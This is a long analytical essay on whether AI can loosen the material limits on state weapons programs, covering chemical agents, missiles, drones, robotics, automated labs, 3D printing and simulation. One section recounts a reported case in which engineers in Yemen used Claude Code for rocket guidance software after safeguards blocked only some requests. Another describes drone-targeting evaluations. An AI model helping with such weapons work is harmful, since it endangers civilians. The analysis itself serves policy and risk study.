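The best-known experiment on AI and chemical weapons was done entirely on a computer. In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak at a conference about how AI for drug discovery could be misused. The company had a generative model that proposed new molecules as possible drugs and normally penalized those it predicted to be toxic. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues changed the model to reward predicted toxicity instead, and steered it toward compounds like the nerve agent VX.

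In under six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included VX, other known chemical weapon agents, and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent. The model ran on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The team published its results in 2022 without the details of the method. Ekins, one of the researchers, recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the journal's editor and reviewers removed further material after the team had made its own cuts. He still asks whether anyone should have done the work.

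Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, concludes that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect a drug-design model, but did not show that the proposed structures are toxic. A second model, trained on data about other compounds, estimated the toxicity scores, and such estimates are least reliable for molecules unlike any in the training data.

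A state that wanted to use the list would have to find out which entries are real candidates. Even at an optimistic rate of one molecule made and tested a day, its chemists would need about 110 years to get through all 40,000. Better prediction could shorten the list greatly, but for each remaining molecule, the chemists would still have to find a practical way to make it, check that it lasts in storage, obtain precursors by the tonne and build a plant.

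Most of these steps are harder with a new molecule. Margaret Kosal, a chemist and security scholar at Georgia Tech, accepts in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* that AI tools may help a sophisticated state program design highly toxic compounds. But she says that even known agents are difficult to make and handle safely, and that chemicals whose properties nobody has studied are more difficult still. A state making a known agent can rely on what earlier programs learned.

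AI tools have since moved beyond proposing molecules. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a working group of 15 experts, finds that planning software can now help chemists work out how to make a molecule and under what conditions, which lowers technical barriers and saves time. The group lists what has historically limited illicit production: tacit knowledge, access to precursors, specialized equipment and supply chains. Planning software helps mainly with tacit knowledge. The group's finding is an informed judgment based on published research and expert presentations, not a measurement of how much time a weapons program would save.

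*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review of AI in chemistry, says that the need for equipment, regulated chemicals and practical expertise limits the risk for now, but that general-purpose models are progressively overcoming these barriers. This is plausible for expertise, but it is much less clear how a model would overcome a shortage of regulated chemicals, except by helping someone buy or make them.

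### Known agents and large chemical industries

Skeptics can add that a state has little use for new agents, because a commander who already has effective weapons gains little from a molecule that might be somewhat more toxic. Iraq's program mostly copied foreign methods. Its products were flawed, but Iraq judged that they had made a significant difference to the war.

A state might also want a new agent because detectors, medical treatments and the treaty's schedules are all built around known chemicals. The OPCW experts estimate that thousands of relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside the current schedules, and they want the organization to use AI to map them before anyone else does. An unlisted agent would matter most for covert killings. This danger predates modern AI. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, and the treaty's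 members added them to the schedules only in 2019, after an attack in England with one of them.

If known agents are good enough, as the skeptics argue, a state with a large chemical industry doesn't need an AI system to invent a weapon or a foreign seller to provide the ingredients. This weakens the skeptics' argument about supply. The United States and the Soviet Union had such industries during the Cold War, and their programs produced most of the 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that states later declared.

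A hypothetical country whose industry makes 10 million tonnes of chemicals a year would produce the weight of Syria's entire declared stockpile in about 70 minutes. This comparison overstates the country's capacity to make weapons, because most of its output would be useless for them and it would have to build or convert plants for the rest. But it would already employ the engineers and own much of the equipment, and it could make precursors without asking another government for a license. The treaty, the risk of discovery and doubts about the weapons' military value would restrain it far more than any shortage of material.

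AI would add little for a country whose chemists already know what they need, or for one with no chemical industry. It could make more difference to a country in between, like Iraq after 1988, which had money, chemists and raw materials and was trying to build the missing plants. AI might help such a country avoid some design errors and failed trial runs, but it would still need equipment, some of which is subject to export controls.

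### Yield, storage and accidents

AI could also help a plant get more from the precursors it has. Suppose a program has enough precursors for 1,000 tonnes of agent but loses half of that to unwanted reactions, bad batches and spoilage. Cutting the loss to a quarter would raise its usable output from 500 tonnes to 750 without another shipment. Output could never exceed 1,000 tonnes, because the reaction determines the most that a given quantity of precursor can yield, but the losses can matter as much as that maximum to a program short of supplies.

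The specialists Bajema and Zarka surveyed saw value in AI for this sort of work, including controlling reactors. Civilian manufacturers want the same improvements, so a state's ordinary industry may already use the software. As with enrichment, a new plant would have little data for the software to learn from.

Iraq might have benefited more from better quality than from greater output. A program whose agent decays in storage has to keep producing it and buying precursors, while a program whose agent lasts can build up a reserve slowly and survive an interruption in supply. AI could help chemists find out why a product is impure, but they would have to make and store new batches to confirm the answer, and storage tests take time.

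The case that AI would make production safer is weaker. Software that detects a failing seal or an overheating reactor could prevent accidents, which injure trained staff and stop work. But Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI cannot eliminate the risks of handling toxic chemicals, and their respondents thought it an exaggeration to say that AI could automate most stages of production. Careful people can also manage much of the danger without AI. From 1992 to 1994, a United Nations group supervised the destruction of Iraq's remaining chemical weapons, some of them leaking or damaged by bombing, and its members suffered no serious injuries.

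## Delivery systems and the need for tests

A state with a stock of uranium, anthrax or nerve agent still needs a delivery system. Developing one mixes thinking and physical work more closely than producing the material does. A guided missile can't stay on course without software, and writing software is one of the things AI does best.

### Software and hardware

Writing guidance software, calculating trajectories, planning an attack and studying test data are mostly intellectual work. Building engines, producing materials that withstand extreme heat, manufacturing reliable parts and conducting flight tests are mostly physical work.

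AI helps more with some of the intellectual work in missile development than with the rest. Engineers have calculated trajectories on ordinary computers for decades, so AI adds little there. Guidance software takes much more skilled labor, and a small program may have few people who can write it. The specialists in Bajema and Zarka's study thought AI could improve missile guidance and targeting. An AI model can also suggest a change to an engine, but somebody has to build the new part and fire the engine to see whether it holds.

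The two kinds of work also depend on each other. If a missile veers off course, the cause may be an error in the code or a badly made part. Guidance software has to suit the missile as built, and engineers learn how that missile behaves largely by flying it.

### Why the payload has to survive the trip

A state that has exploded a nuclear device in a test tunnel still has to turn it into a missile warhead. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) lists four things a state has to consider for a warhead on an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM): size, mass, explosive yield and reliability. The warhead has to fit inside the re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects it on the way back through the atmosphere. Extra mass shortens the missile's range. Reliability depends partly on whether the warhead withstands the stresses of flight.

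A state can avoid some tests by accepting a worse weapon. North Korea has never flown an ICBM on the path it would take in a war, according to 38 North's *Assessing North Korea’s Five-Year Effort to Develop 13 New Nuclear and Missile Systems* (2026). Its missiles probably carry sturdy re-entry vehicles that are likely to survive re-entry even without a full-range test. These vehicles are much less accurate, but still accurate enough to threaten a city.

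Biological and chemical agents also have to survive release. A living organism may die in flight or as it leaves the weapon, and much of a chemical agent is lost after release. Bajema and Zarka write that AI does not solve the problem of keeping organisms alive and effective for dispersal. Civilian industry has little reason to study that problem, so a model would have little data to learn from. They think AI could help design devices for chemical agents, but that a program would still need a lot of hands-on experimentation.

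### A rocket test in Yemen

The clearest public case of AI in a missile program comes from Anthropic's September 2026 document on misuse, which describes a group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen. Their three programs covered a guided rocket that used cheap commercial electronics, a multi-stage ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a set of missiles that included a version with a hypersonic glide vehicle, which maneuvers through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Anthropic classed the case as conventional weapons work and named no government or movement behind it.

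The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers to develop software that steers and stabilizes a vehicle in flight, and to run a flight simulation. They managed several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests.

The engineers then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours they went back to Claude to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but they had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

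The engineers still had to launch the rocket to find out whether it worked. They had software, a reviewer for that software and a simulation, but none of these gave them a clear enough warning to call off the launch. Better models will presumably catch more mistakes beforehand, but a team that has never flown its rocket can't be sure that its simulation matches how the rocket will fly.

AI also seems to have sped up the group's preparation for another test. The group had no software engineers, and without Claude it might have had to find one before it could start analyzing the flight data. The time saved is unknown because Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude found the fault or whether the group flew again.

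A hypothetical program shows why the time between tests matters. Suppose a missile needs ten test flights. Between flights, the team spends six weeks on analysis and redesign, then ten weeks building and preparing the next missile. The nine intervals add up to 144 weeks. If AI cuts analysis and redesign to one week, the total falls to 99 weeks. If better analysis also makes three of the ten flights unnecessary, the total falls to 66 weeks, less than half the original time, although each missile still takes as long to build.

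The time saved could be even larger if the faults are in the software, because a team that expects to change only the code can build several rockets in advance, and analysis then accounts for most of the wait. But a team with few rockets can waste them if fast answers lead it to launch too early.

Anthropic says that in the Yemen case and three others involving weapons software, the people already had the expertise and access to the hardware. In Yemen, Claude filled one gap for a team that had most of what it needed, so the case doesn't show that AI can create a missile program. Anthropic saw only part of that program, so nobody outside the program can say how much of the work was software.

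### Anthropic's drone tests

Anthropic published its own weapons evaluations alongside that document, in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). The company's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, asked models to write flight software for a small simulated drone. Each model got a written brief and a fixed number of practice flights, usually 12. After each flight, the model received the kind of data a human engineer would collect, changed its code and tried again.

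The drone had three tasks: to fly into a vehicle that someone had already pointed out to it, to drop a payload within five meters of a target, and to reach a destination when GPS might be missing or false. The table gives success rates for some settings of the first two tasks. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and the other models are versions of Claude.

| Setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
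|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, easily visible car | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit a car moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Drop on a still target | Nearly all | 92% | Nearly all | 83% | 92% |
| Drop on a moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under half |
| Drop on a weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

Most of the models failed in harder conditions. Opus 5 hit the target on 20% of 540 launches across all nine settings of the vehicle task, and no model could consistently handle camouflage, decoys or a driver trying to escape. On the navigation task, every model except Sonnet 5 could usually stop within a meter or two of the destination while GPS worked. When GPS dropped out, Opus 5 stopped within five meters on about a third of its flights. All the models did badly when the GPS signal was subtly false.

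These results show that AI can do a large part of the software work on its own. They don't measure how much AI helps human engineers, since none attempted the tasks with and without it. Anthropic considers the scores a floor, because a real team could look things up, reuse existing software and correct the model's mistakes. But the simulated scenery was much simpler than a real landscape, and Anthropic writes that for weapons engineering "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware." It expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

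The models also relied on tests, improving their code by crashing simulated drones that cost nothing to replace. A missile program that learns the same way has to build another missile for each test. The results therefore apply much better to small drones than to long-range missiles, for which Anthropic has published no comparable evaluation.

Kimi K3 was far behind the best model on most tasks, but its scores may matter as much to a state. A government can run Kimi K3 on its own computers, where no company can block a request or close an account.

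### North Korea's 300 launches

North Korea has built long-range missiles despite heavy sanctions, and outsiders have tracked many of its launches. It acquired Soviet-designed Scud missiles in 1976, copied them and started flight tests in 1984. It has since launched more than 300 missiles and space rockets, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023, updated January 2026). About half the launches failed up to 1994, compared with roughly 23% between 1994 and 2011 and 15% between 2011 and 2023.

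These rates show roughly how many launches better engineering can avoid. A program that needs ten successful flights will make about 20 launches if half of them fail, about 12 if 15% fail, and ten even with perfect engineering. AI could help a beginner avoid the extra eight launches, but North Korea reached its lower failure rate partly by making many launches.

The total of 300 launches overstates how many tests a missile needs because it covers many different missiles, and the Center points out that some launches were military exercises, demonstrations or political messages. Counts also vary. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) lists 16 launches under Kim Jong Il, who ruled from 1994 to 2011, while the Center's figures add up to 44, including some cruise missiles. NTI's *The CNS North Korea Missile Test Database* includes only missiles that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km.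 Yang's *76% Success Rate North Missile... Where Did It Get the Technology From?* reports a count based on NTI's work in which 156 of 204 missiles succeeded, but only five of the first ten did.

Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are a better guide to what one difficult system requires. North Korea successfully tested two types in 2017, then flight-tested ICBMs more than a dozen times between 2022 and 2024, according to testimony in the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026). The later tests included at least three new types, so each type flew fairly few times.

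Experience seems to have reduced the number of flight tests further. North Korea's first solid-fuel ICBM flew in April 2023 and was probably in service by December of that year, according to 38 North. Its successor had flown only once by January 2026. A country that has flown many smaller solid-fuel missiles has already learned much of what it needs to build a larger one, and a newcomer with the same AI model would lack that experience.

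New capabilities still require more flights. In June 2024 North Korea tried to release several warheads from one missile, and the test probably failed. 38 North estimates that North Korea would need at least several successful flights over a few years before deploying such a missile. It also sees no clear public evidence that North Korea has flown a hypersonic glide vehicle successfully. Even component upgrades can involve a launch. On October 12, 2026, North Korea fired a missile to improve one key component, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea reports test-firing of 'tactical' ballistic missile to improve weapons systems* (2026). Its November 4 launch was the fourth weapons test in a week, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea says test-fired new air defense missile system, long-range cruise missile* (2026).

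Most of the knowledge behind these weapons is old. 38 North dates the technologies in North Korea's latest five-year plan to the 1940s through the 1970s. Yet of the 13 systems in the plan, only four were probably in service five years later. Some of the delays had other causes, such as the lack of a large enough submarine, but half-century-old knowledge did not make the remaining work quick.

This record can't show how much AI would have helped, since most of it predates useful AI. The causes of later improvements will also be hard to identify. The commander of US forces in Korea said in 2025 that Russia was giving North Korea more missile-related technology, expertise and materials, so any improvement in North Korea's missiles may be due to Russian help rather than AI.

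How many tests a state needs also depends on how sure it wants to be that its missiles will work. A US official quoted by The Washington Times (2025) doubted that North Korea could have great confidence in its ICBMs and re-entry vehicles in a crisis. But an enemy that might lose a city can't rely on the missile failing. A government that mainly wants to deter an attack can therefore stop testing much earlier than one that plans to destroy specific military targets.

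### Iraq fills its bombs

Iraq's biological program shows that a state can have both an agent and a working missile and still lack a good weapon. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), a history by United Nations inspectors, reports that the program restarted in 1985 and had begun testing ways to spread agents by early 1988. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq increased production and turned to making weapons. By its own admission, it did this between December 1990 and January 1991, according to the Wisconsin Project, which tracks weapons programs.

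Iraq later declared that it had filled 157 aerial bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and destroyed them all in 1991. Inspectors verified 128 of the bombs. Iraq had already modified foreign missiles and built a large stock of chemical munitions, so it didn't have to invent a way to reach its targets.

*Iraq's biological weapons. The past as future?* (1997), an article in the medical journal JAMA, concluded that Iraq's biological arsenal would probably have been militarily ineffective because it was small, it would have spread the agents inefficiently, and the opposing coalition controlled the air. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, judged that Iraq had developed its bacteria and toxins adequately by 1991 but that its munitions were not the most effective.

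Richard Spertzel, a biological weapons expert on the UN inspection team, disagreed about the result. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the weapons may not have been ideal but would have been effective. He believed Iraq had built them for strategic purposes rather than for the battlefield. The two judgments are partly compatible, since a weapon that does little to an army with protective equipment may still kill unprotected people. Iraq never used the weapons, so nobody can settle the disagreement.

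All of these sources agree that the munitions were less advanced than the agents inside them. This was partly because of haste. Iraq had worked on its agents for about five years but had only months to turn them into weapons after the invasion of Kuwait. With more time, its engineers might have fixed the worst problems. AI could have helped them plan trials and interpret the results, but they would still have had to carry out the trials in the short time before the war.

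### What cheap drones change

In 1990 Iraq also looked into turning a MiG-21 fighter into a drone. Inspectors found no evidence that the project continued after 1991. Governments can now buy small drones from a shop, which makes one part of delivery much easier, though how much that helps depends on the weapon.

Drones change very little for nuclear weapons. A drone that carries a few kilograms cannot deliver a warhead that may weigh hundreds. Larger drones can carry more but cost far more, and 38 North expects North Korea's large drones to be extremely vulnerable over defended territory. North Korea has also built an underwater drone to carry a nuclear weapon. 38 North considers it much worse than the country's missiles in speed, accuracy and lethality, and thinks its value is mostly political.

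Drones are useful for delivering chemical weapons mainly when the attacker needs only a small amount. A drone that lifts five kilograms would need 200 flights to carry one tonne, so it is a poor replacement for the shells and bombs of a large army. It is much better suited to sabotage or a targeted killing. Bajema and Zarka say drone delivery could create new risks in combination with AI.

Weight is less of an obstacle for biological weapons, but a drone does not keep the agent alive. Bajema and Zarka's respondents thought AI could help plan a drone's route and 3D printing could supply custom equipment. They expected the equipment to be of more practical use for chemical agents than for biological ones. These are opinions about what might be possible, and there seems to be no public evidence that a state program has made such a system work.

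AI can also speed up drone development more than missile development. A team may wait weeks to replace a lost missile but can replace a cheap drone and fly again the next day. Almost all the time between drone flights then goes to finding the fault and rewriting the software, work that AI speeds up. Anthropic's September document describes a small team in Russia, probably freelancers rather than a state body, that used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. The team tested its work in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Not long ago, such a project would have needed a larger group of engineers.

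But a drone meant to carry a chemical or biological weapon needs more than a flight test. A team can see at once whether the drone reached its target, but finding out whether the agent survived its release takes separate trials with dangerous material, and cheaper aircraft don't make those trials faster.

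## Whether robots, new machines and simulation loosen the limits

The main reply to the skeptics is that people build physical capacity with knowledge, so AI may loosen the material limits as well as help a program work within them. For example, small drones are cheap because engineers found cheaper ways to make motors, batteries and sensors. Enrichment plants shrank because engineers developed centrifuges, which use about a fiftieth of the electricity per SWU that gaseous diffusion did.

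An AI model only produces information, which something else has to turn into physical work. Bajema and Zarka argue that today's AI can directly affect a part of weapons development only after somebody has converted that part into data or automated the manual work. Simulation relies on data, while robots and 3D printers do manual work. A state must obtain the data or the machines before AI can improve them.

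### Robots in factories and kitchens

A model that controls a robot turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Factory robots have repeated fixed movements for decades, but the newer models can also handle objects that are not always in the same place. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model of this kind on November 10.

At two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots using the model picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Google DeepMind also tried the model on more than 200 other tasks, where it succeeded 30% to 100% more often than earlier models and worked 20% to 30% faster.

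One of those tasks was pipetting, or transferring small amounts of liquid, which is one of the most common jobs in a biology laboratory. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports that the robots' manufacturer needed only a few weeks of extra training to improve the model's performance markedly, and that performance dropped little on the real production line. But the companies called the Mercedes trial a proof of concept and did not disclose how fast the robots worked or how many attempts they made, so a 96% success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 2,400 in 2,500.

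Success rates also vary widely between tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, lists 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model had never managed to close the toolbox or sweep up the rubbish, so progress was fast, but a robot that fails at sweeping about half the time is not ready to clean up a spill of dangerous material.

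Even a 96% success rate per step is low for a long procedure. If a procedure has 50 steps and the robot completes each one 96% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only 13% of the time. To succeed nine times out of ten, it would need to complete each step about 99.8% of the time. A robot that notices and corrects its own mistakes can succeed as often with a lower rate per step, if the mistakes are reversible.

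General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had each model control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The model practiced each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, the robots put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry in the washing machine.

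Real robots are harder to control than simulated ones. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use. For two years, the leading system's odds of outscoring the same 2024 system doubled about every five months, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. If the faster pace holds for another year, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks, compared with about a quarter at the slower pace.

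The faster forecast extrapolates from three months of data, and most of the recent jump came from two models released eight days apart. Still, Playground also found the improvement in precision work, where the best systems had made no measurable progress in the year to August.

### From dishes to dangerous material

None of these tests involved pathogens, toxic chemicals or radioactive material, and they tolerated mistakes that a weapons plant could not. In the simulated plant-watering task, Artificial Analysis counted an attempt as a success if the robot spilled no more than 20% of the water. Playground's 30 minutes per completed task is roughly the time for ten three-minute attempts, nine of which fail. After a failure in a kitchen, somebody can put the dish back on the table, but in a containment laboratory, somebody may have to put on a protective suit, decontaminate the room and throw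 away the batch. A robot that saves labor on safe work could therefore add to it when the work is dangerous.

The other difficulty is unfamiliar work. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which four leading general-purpose models, all older than GPT-6.2 Astra, did better than specialized robot models at following instructions and understanding space. But all four fell behind a specialized model at jobs such as opening doors and pouring, and did worse when the camera image was poor. One model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

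The missing skill could be stated in one sentence, as could the Soviet physicists' trick with the greased thread. Such advice works well when somebody already knows what to say. When a program is making something for the first time, often nobody knows why a step fails, so nobody can give the robot the right hint.

Robots cannot fall ill, which gives them a clear advantage in hazardous work. A government that would hesitate to lose trained staff might accept losing machines. But this advantage is partly old, because reprocessing plants have handled spent fuel by remote control since the 1940s, with a person watching and steering. AI could replace some of those operators, or let one person supervise several machines. The plants would still need shielding, and someone to repair machines that have become radioactive.

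### Automated laboratories

An automated laboratory is much less ambitious than a humanoid robot, and probably more useful to a weapons program. Machines move samples between instruments in fixed positions, so unexpected situations are rare. An AI model or scientists supply a list of experiments, the machines carry them out, and the results inform the next list.

Some of the gain comes from longer working hours. A laboratory that runs day and night operates for 168 hours a week, about four times as long as one with a 40-hour week. It can also run more experiments at once, which saves time even when the biology can't be sped up. Suppose a culture takes two days to grow and a team needs 100 experiments to get a process right. Running five at a time takes 20 rounds, or 40 days, while running 25 at a time takes four rounds, or eight days.

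That calculation assumes that the team could have planned all 100 experiments in advance. If each round depends on the results of the last, the team may learn less from four large rounds than from 20 small ones. AI can help by picking a varied set of experiments and analyzing all the results overnight. The calculation also assumes that the program has space for 25 cultures at once. With dangerous organisms, that requires more containment equipment, which a newcomer lacks.

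Automation might also make tacit knowledge less of a barrier, because a machine records every movement, temperature and delay, while a technician's habits are hard to write down. If the Soviet institute that designed the anthrax weapon and the plant at Stepnogorsk had used identical machines, the designers could have sent the plant their program along with their protocols, leaving its staff fewer missing details to work out.

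They would not have avoided all of the five-year delay. The plant worked on a much larger scale with different equipment, and a laboratory machine's program is a poor guide to how a large tank will behave. Bajema and Zarka add that AI can also require new tacit knowledge, because teams have to learn to work with the new systems. Somebody at the plant has to recognize a blocked tube or a badly calibrated sensor, and a secret program can't easily call the manufacturer for help.

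Automated laboratories therefore help most with repeated small-scale work that somebody has already made reliable by hand. They suit large research institutes, which can afford the machines and have staff to maintain them. A state without such institutes would have to buy the laboratory in addition to everything else its weapons program needs.

### Printing parts that a state cannot import

A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital design, a process that industry calls additive manufacturing. Printers that make metal parts usually melt powder with a laser or an electron beam. A state that can print a part does not have to import it, so no foreign supplier has to get an export license for it.

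*3-D Printing the Bomb?* (Volpe and Kroenig, 2015) warned that 3D printing could make it easier for states to build nuclear weapons and harder for others to detect and stop them. A month later, Nelson (2015) replied in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation*. She agreed that 3D printing was changing proliferation, but presented her article as a correction to the alarm. Volpe gave a more balanced account in a later article on 3D printing and nuclear programs. He still argued that printing makes weapons easier to produce, and added that it makes civilian and military aims harder to tell apart, but he thought it might eventually reveal more about which states want a bomb.

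Allison and Herzog update the argument by adding AI that helps design the parts. Their example is centrifuge parts made of special steel, and they expect 3D printing and computer-controlled machining to reduce the need for conspicuous factories.

The weak point in this argument is that a printed part can have the right shape and still fail. Printed metal can contain tiny holes or internal stresses, and its surface is often too rough to use without further machining. A small hole may not matter in a bracket, but it can destroy a part that spins very fast or holds hot gas under pressure. Manufacturers therefore inspect and test printed parts before using them, and aircraft makers can spend years on this certification. A weapons program can set its own standards and accept more breakdowns, but a part that is too weak for its job will still fail.

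A state that prints a part no longer needs to import it, but it does need the printer, suitable powder, equipment to finish the part and instruments to inspect it. Governments can require licenses for these as well. Ordinary industrial printers are the hardest to control because they have many legitimate buyers.

AI can help with the quality problem by spotting defects as the printer works and adjusting the settings. A program that needs 1,000 good parts would have to print about 1,670 if 40% fail inspection, but only about 1,110 if AI cuts failures to 10%, which saves a third of the machine time and powder. As with centrifuge maintenance, the software needs records of good and bad parts, and a new program has few of either.

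How much printing matters to nuclear weapons depends on whether parts are the obstacle. If Kemp is right that most states could already make a basic centrifuge with ordinary tools, printing just gives them another way to make one. It would help more with advanced machines that few countries can make, but those also need the best materials and the greatest precision. More than ten years after the first warnings, there seems to be no public case of a state that relied on printed parts to make its fissile material. Secrecy could hide such a case, but the lack of public cases suggests that printing has not yet been the shortcut Volpe and Kroenig feared.

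Printing probably matters sooner for delivery systems. Commercial rocket companies print engine parts so they can change a design and make the new version quickly, without new tooling. A missile program could shorten the wait between tests in the same way. Drone parts are easier to print, since many are plastic and carry little load.

### Simulation in place of experiment

A simulation predicts the result of a test from equations, measurements of how materials behave and a description of the thing to be tested. If the prediction is reliable, engineers can skip some experiments. To find out whether it is reliable, they have to compare earlier predictions with what happened.

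The United States can maintain its nuclear warheads without exploding any because it has records from the 1,054 nuclear tests it conducted between 1945 and 1992. It did so for the three decades after the last test. Scientists in its stockpile stewardship program combine computer simulations with inspections of aging warheads and laboratory experiments that produce no nuclear explosion, and they check their models against the old tests. Most of their questions concern weapons that worked when they were new, so they rarely have to trust a simulation far outside what earlier teams measured.

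Simulations had predicted that the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California that serves this program, would ignite fusion fuel in a campaign that ended in 2012. The campaign failed, and the facility first achieved ignition in December 2022. The laboratory needed another ten years of experiments even though it had some of the world's best computers, physicists and data.

A newcomer can obtain much of the same physics and a very fast computer. Allison and Herzog note that many simulation tools are commercial or open source, and they expect these tools to help states avoid tests that outsiders could observe. But the newcomer has no test record of its own to check its simulations against. It can compare two simulations, but both may contain the same mistake. An AI model that imitates a slow simulation gives answers faster but copies the simulation's errors.

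A harmless example shows the value of test data. Suppose a factory has 100 possible valve designs, five of which would work, and uses a simulation to decide which to build.

| Simulation | Working designs it approves | Faulty designs it approves | Valves the factory has to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked against past tests | 90% | 10% | 14 |
| Never checked | 60% | 40% | 41 |

The checked simulation saves 86 of the 100 experiments and keeps nearly all the good designs. The unchecked one still saves 59, so a newcomer would gain something from it. But it rejects two of the five working designs, and nobody at the factory can know this, because the factory never builds rejected designs. These percentages are invented, and a real newcomer would not know its own, so it could not tell how far to trust the results.

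A state can also build a crude nuclear weapon without simulation or tests. South Africa built six nuclear bombs by the end of the 1980s and never exploded one. Simulation is therefore less important for a first bomb than for smaller and more efficient weapons, such as a warhead that has to fit on a missile. The lack of test data is also most limiting for those weapons.

Outside nuclear weapons, the amount of available data varies widely by type of weapon. Chemical companies have simulated ordinary industrial processes for decades and checked the results against real plants, so a state with such companies starts with good models. Aerodynamics is also well understood at ordinary speeds, though the Yemen engineers' rocket still did not fly as planned. Living organisms are the hardest to simulate, and data on how pathogens survive in a weapon are scarce.

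A newcomer can build up its own data only by doing experiments. Each test shows whether the design works and also improves the simulation. AI could help a program choose the most informative tests, so that it needs fewer over the years, but the program would still have to run the first few before it saw that benefit.

### Can states absorb new technology?

All three routes assume that weapons programs can use new technology well. Alexander Montgomery doubts that they can, because earlier technologies helped nuclear programs less than expected. Libya's crates of centrifuge parts fit this pattern.

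Allison and Herzog reply that states will already have people who use general-purpose AI well. They also expect AI to pass on tacit knowledge automatically, and think it could change what governments want. A state that had ruled out a bomb as too complicated may reconsider once the task looks feasible.

The reply is convincing for a language model, which an engineer can start using in an afternoon, but much weaker for the machines discussed here. A robot, a metal printer or an automated laboratory has to be installed, calibrated, supplied and repaired, and weak programs failed at these same tasks in the past. If AI can loosen the physical limits only through hardware, then Montgomery's argument, which is about hardware, applies to the most important part of the claim.

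Recent robotics results offer Allison and Herzog some support even here. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system built specifically to control robots. If that lasts, a state could buy an ordinary robot and use a commercial model to control it, without assembling a team of robotics specialists. The contest that 新智元 describes is evidence against this for difficult handling, but it tested older models. The Mercedes trial brought together Google, a robot manufacturer and one of the world's most experienced carmakers for a single sorting task. Such cooperation would be hard in a divided and secretive program.

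In their mathematical model of the race between weapons technology and detection, Allison and Herzog cap the technology available to proliferators because they accept that materials and production capacity limit even a superintelligent designer. Their index of that technology starts at 20 and cannot pass 120. Raising the ceiling to 140 increased the expected number of undetected attempts to build a bomb over ten years by about 15% when AI advanced very fast, but made almost no difference when it advanced slowly.

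These numbers were chosen because they seemed plausible, so the 15% is not a forecast. The pattern still makes sense because, under Amdahl's formula, better machines matter most once AI has made the thinking fast.

### Which limits would move first

The limits that civilian companies are already paying to loosen are the most likely to loosen early. Bajema and Zarka expect commercial AI to overlap most with chemical and biological weapons development and much less with nuclear weapons development. Drug companies want faster laboratories and chemical companies want fewer wasted batches, while only a handful of companies enrich uranium.

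Small-scale laboratory work on pathogens and chemicals will therefore probably speed up first, in states that already have good laboratories. Chemical production should follow, because the plants have sensors and tested models, though a larger plant takes longer to change than a laboratory. Missile programs can already speed up their software work and may soon produce some parts more quickly, but they will still need flight tests. Centrifuge manufacture and maintenance will probably speed up last. The separative work needed for a kilogram of enriched uranium and the energy a reactor must produce to make plutonium will not change.

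Since weapons programs are secret, the earliest evidence is likely to come from civilian industry:

| Limit | What could loosen it | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|
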